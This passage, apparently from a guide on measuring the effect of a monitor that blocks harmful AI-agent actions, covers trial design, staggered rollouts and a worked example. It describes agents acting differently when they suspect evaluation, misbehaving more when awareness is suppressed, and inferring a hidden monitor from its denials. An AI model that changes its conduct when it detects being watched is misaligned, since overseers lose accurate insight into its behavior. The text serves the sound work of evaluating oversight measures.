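When comparing sessions with and without a notice, the analyst has to include all sessions, not only flagged ones. The notice can change an agent's behavior before its first flag, so the flagged sessions in the two groups may not be comparable. The analyst can still use the first-flag comparison from the earlier trials to estimate the effect of blocking among agents with the same notice.

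Agents without a notice may still suspect that someone is watching. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which misbehavior increased when researchers suppressed models' awareness of being evaluated. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute counted how often a model mentioned a test unprompted and asked the model to tell test sessions from real ones. A team could adapt both checks.

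Denials can also reveal the monitor. *Noticing the Watcher* found that agents sometimes inferred a hidden monitor from its blocks. Agents in the group with blocking but no notice can therefore be assumed unaware of the monitor only until their first denial. Their later behavior reflects both the denial and what they inferred from it. If agents keep notes between sessions, the team should assign whole users or repositories to a group so that notes about denials don't reach agents in another group.

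### Rolling out blocking in stages

The two-by-two trial is too short to measure habits that develop over months. A staggered rollout, in which the company switches on blocking for a few teams at a time in random order, can measure them. With 20 engineering teams, for example, five might switch each month. After two months, the company can compare the ten teams that have switched with the ten that haven't. Both groups have received the same model updates, so the effect of an update is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of blocking.

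The rollout also shows how the effect changes with experience. In the third month, some teams have had blocking for three months and others for only one. If users in the first group review less of the agent's work, that suggests people review less the longer they have blocking. With only 20 teams, though, the company may miss a small change.

Once every team has switched to blocking, the company has no comparison group. It should therefore keep a few randomly chosen teams in log-only mode, while still blocking actions that are too dangerous to run. It could instead keep a random share of every team's sessions in log-only mode, but users who have learned to rely on the monitor may check those sessions less carefully too. Teams that stay entirely in log-only mode keep more of their habits from before blocking.

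Suppose that agents carried out 120 harmful actions per 100,000 before the rollout. A year later, they carry out 30 per 100,000 in teams with blocking and 90 in teams that still only log. The estimated effect of blocking is the difference between the two groups, 60 per 100,000. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 90, because it would include the drop of 30 from changes that reached both groups, such as a better model, clearer prompts or fewer attacks.

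Each part of the design therefore measures a different change:

| Comparison | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Notice or no notice, with the monitor only logging | The effect of telling the agent about the monitor |
| Blocking or no blocking, with the same instructions | The effect of denials within a session |
| Teams that switched early or late, in the same month | Changes in local habits as people gain experience with blocking |
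| The continuing log-only group, now and before the rollout | Changes that reached everyone, including attackers' methods, prompts, training and unrelated updates |

The last comparison can't show which of those changes caused the difference. The company can isolate some of them, for example by running the old and new models on the same saved requests. Changes in attackers' behavior are harder to isolate, because attackers may not know which teams block. If most of their attempts fail, they may give up on the whole company, and harm in the log-only teams would then be lower than if the company switched blocking off everywhere.
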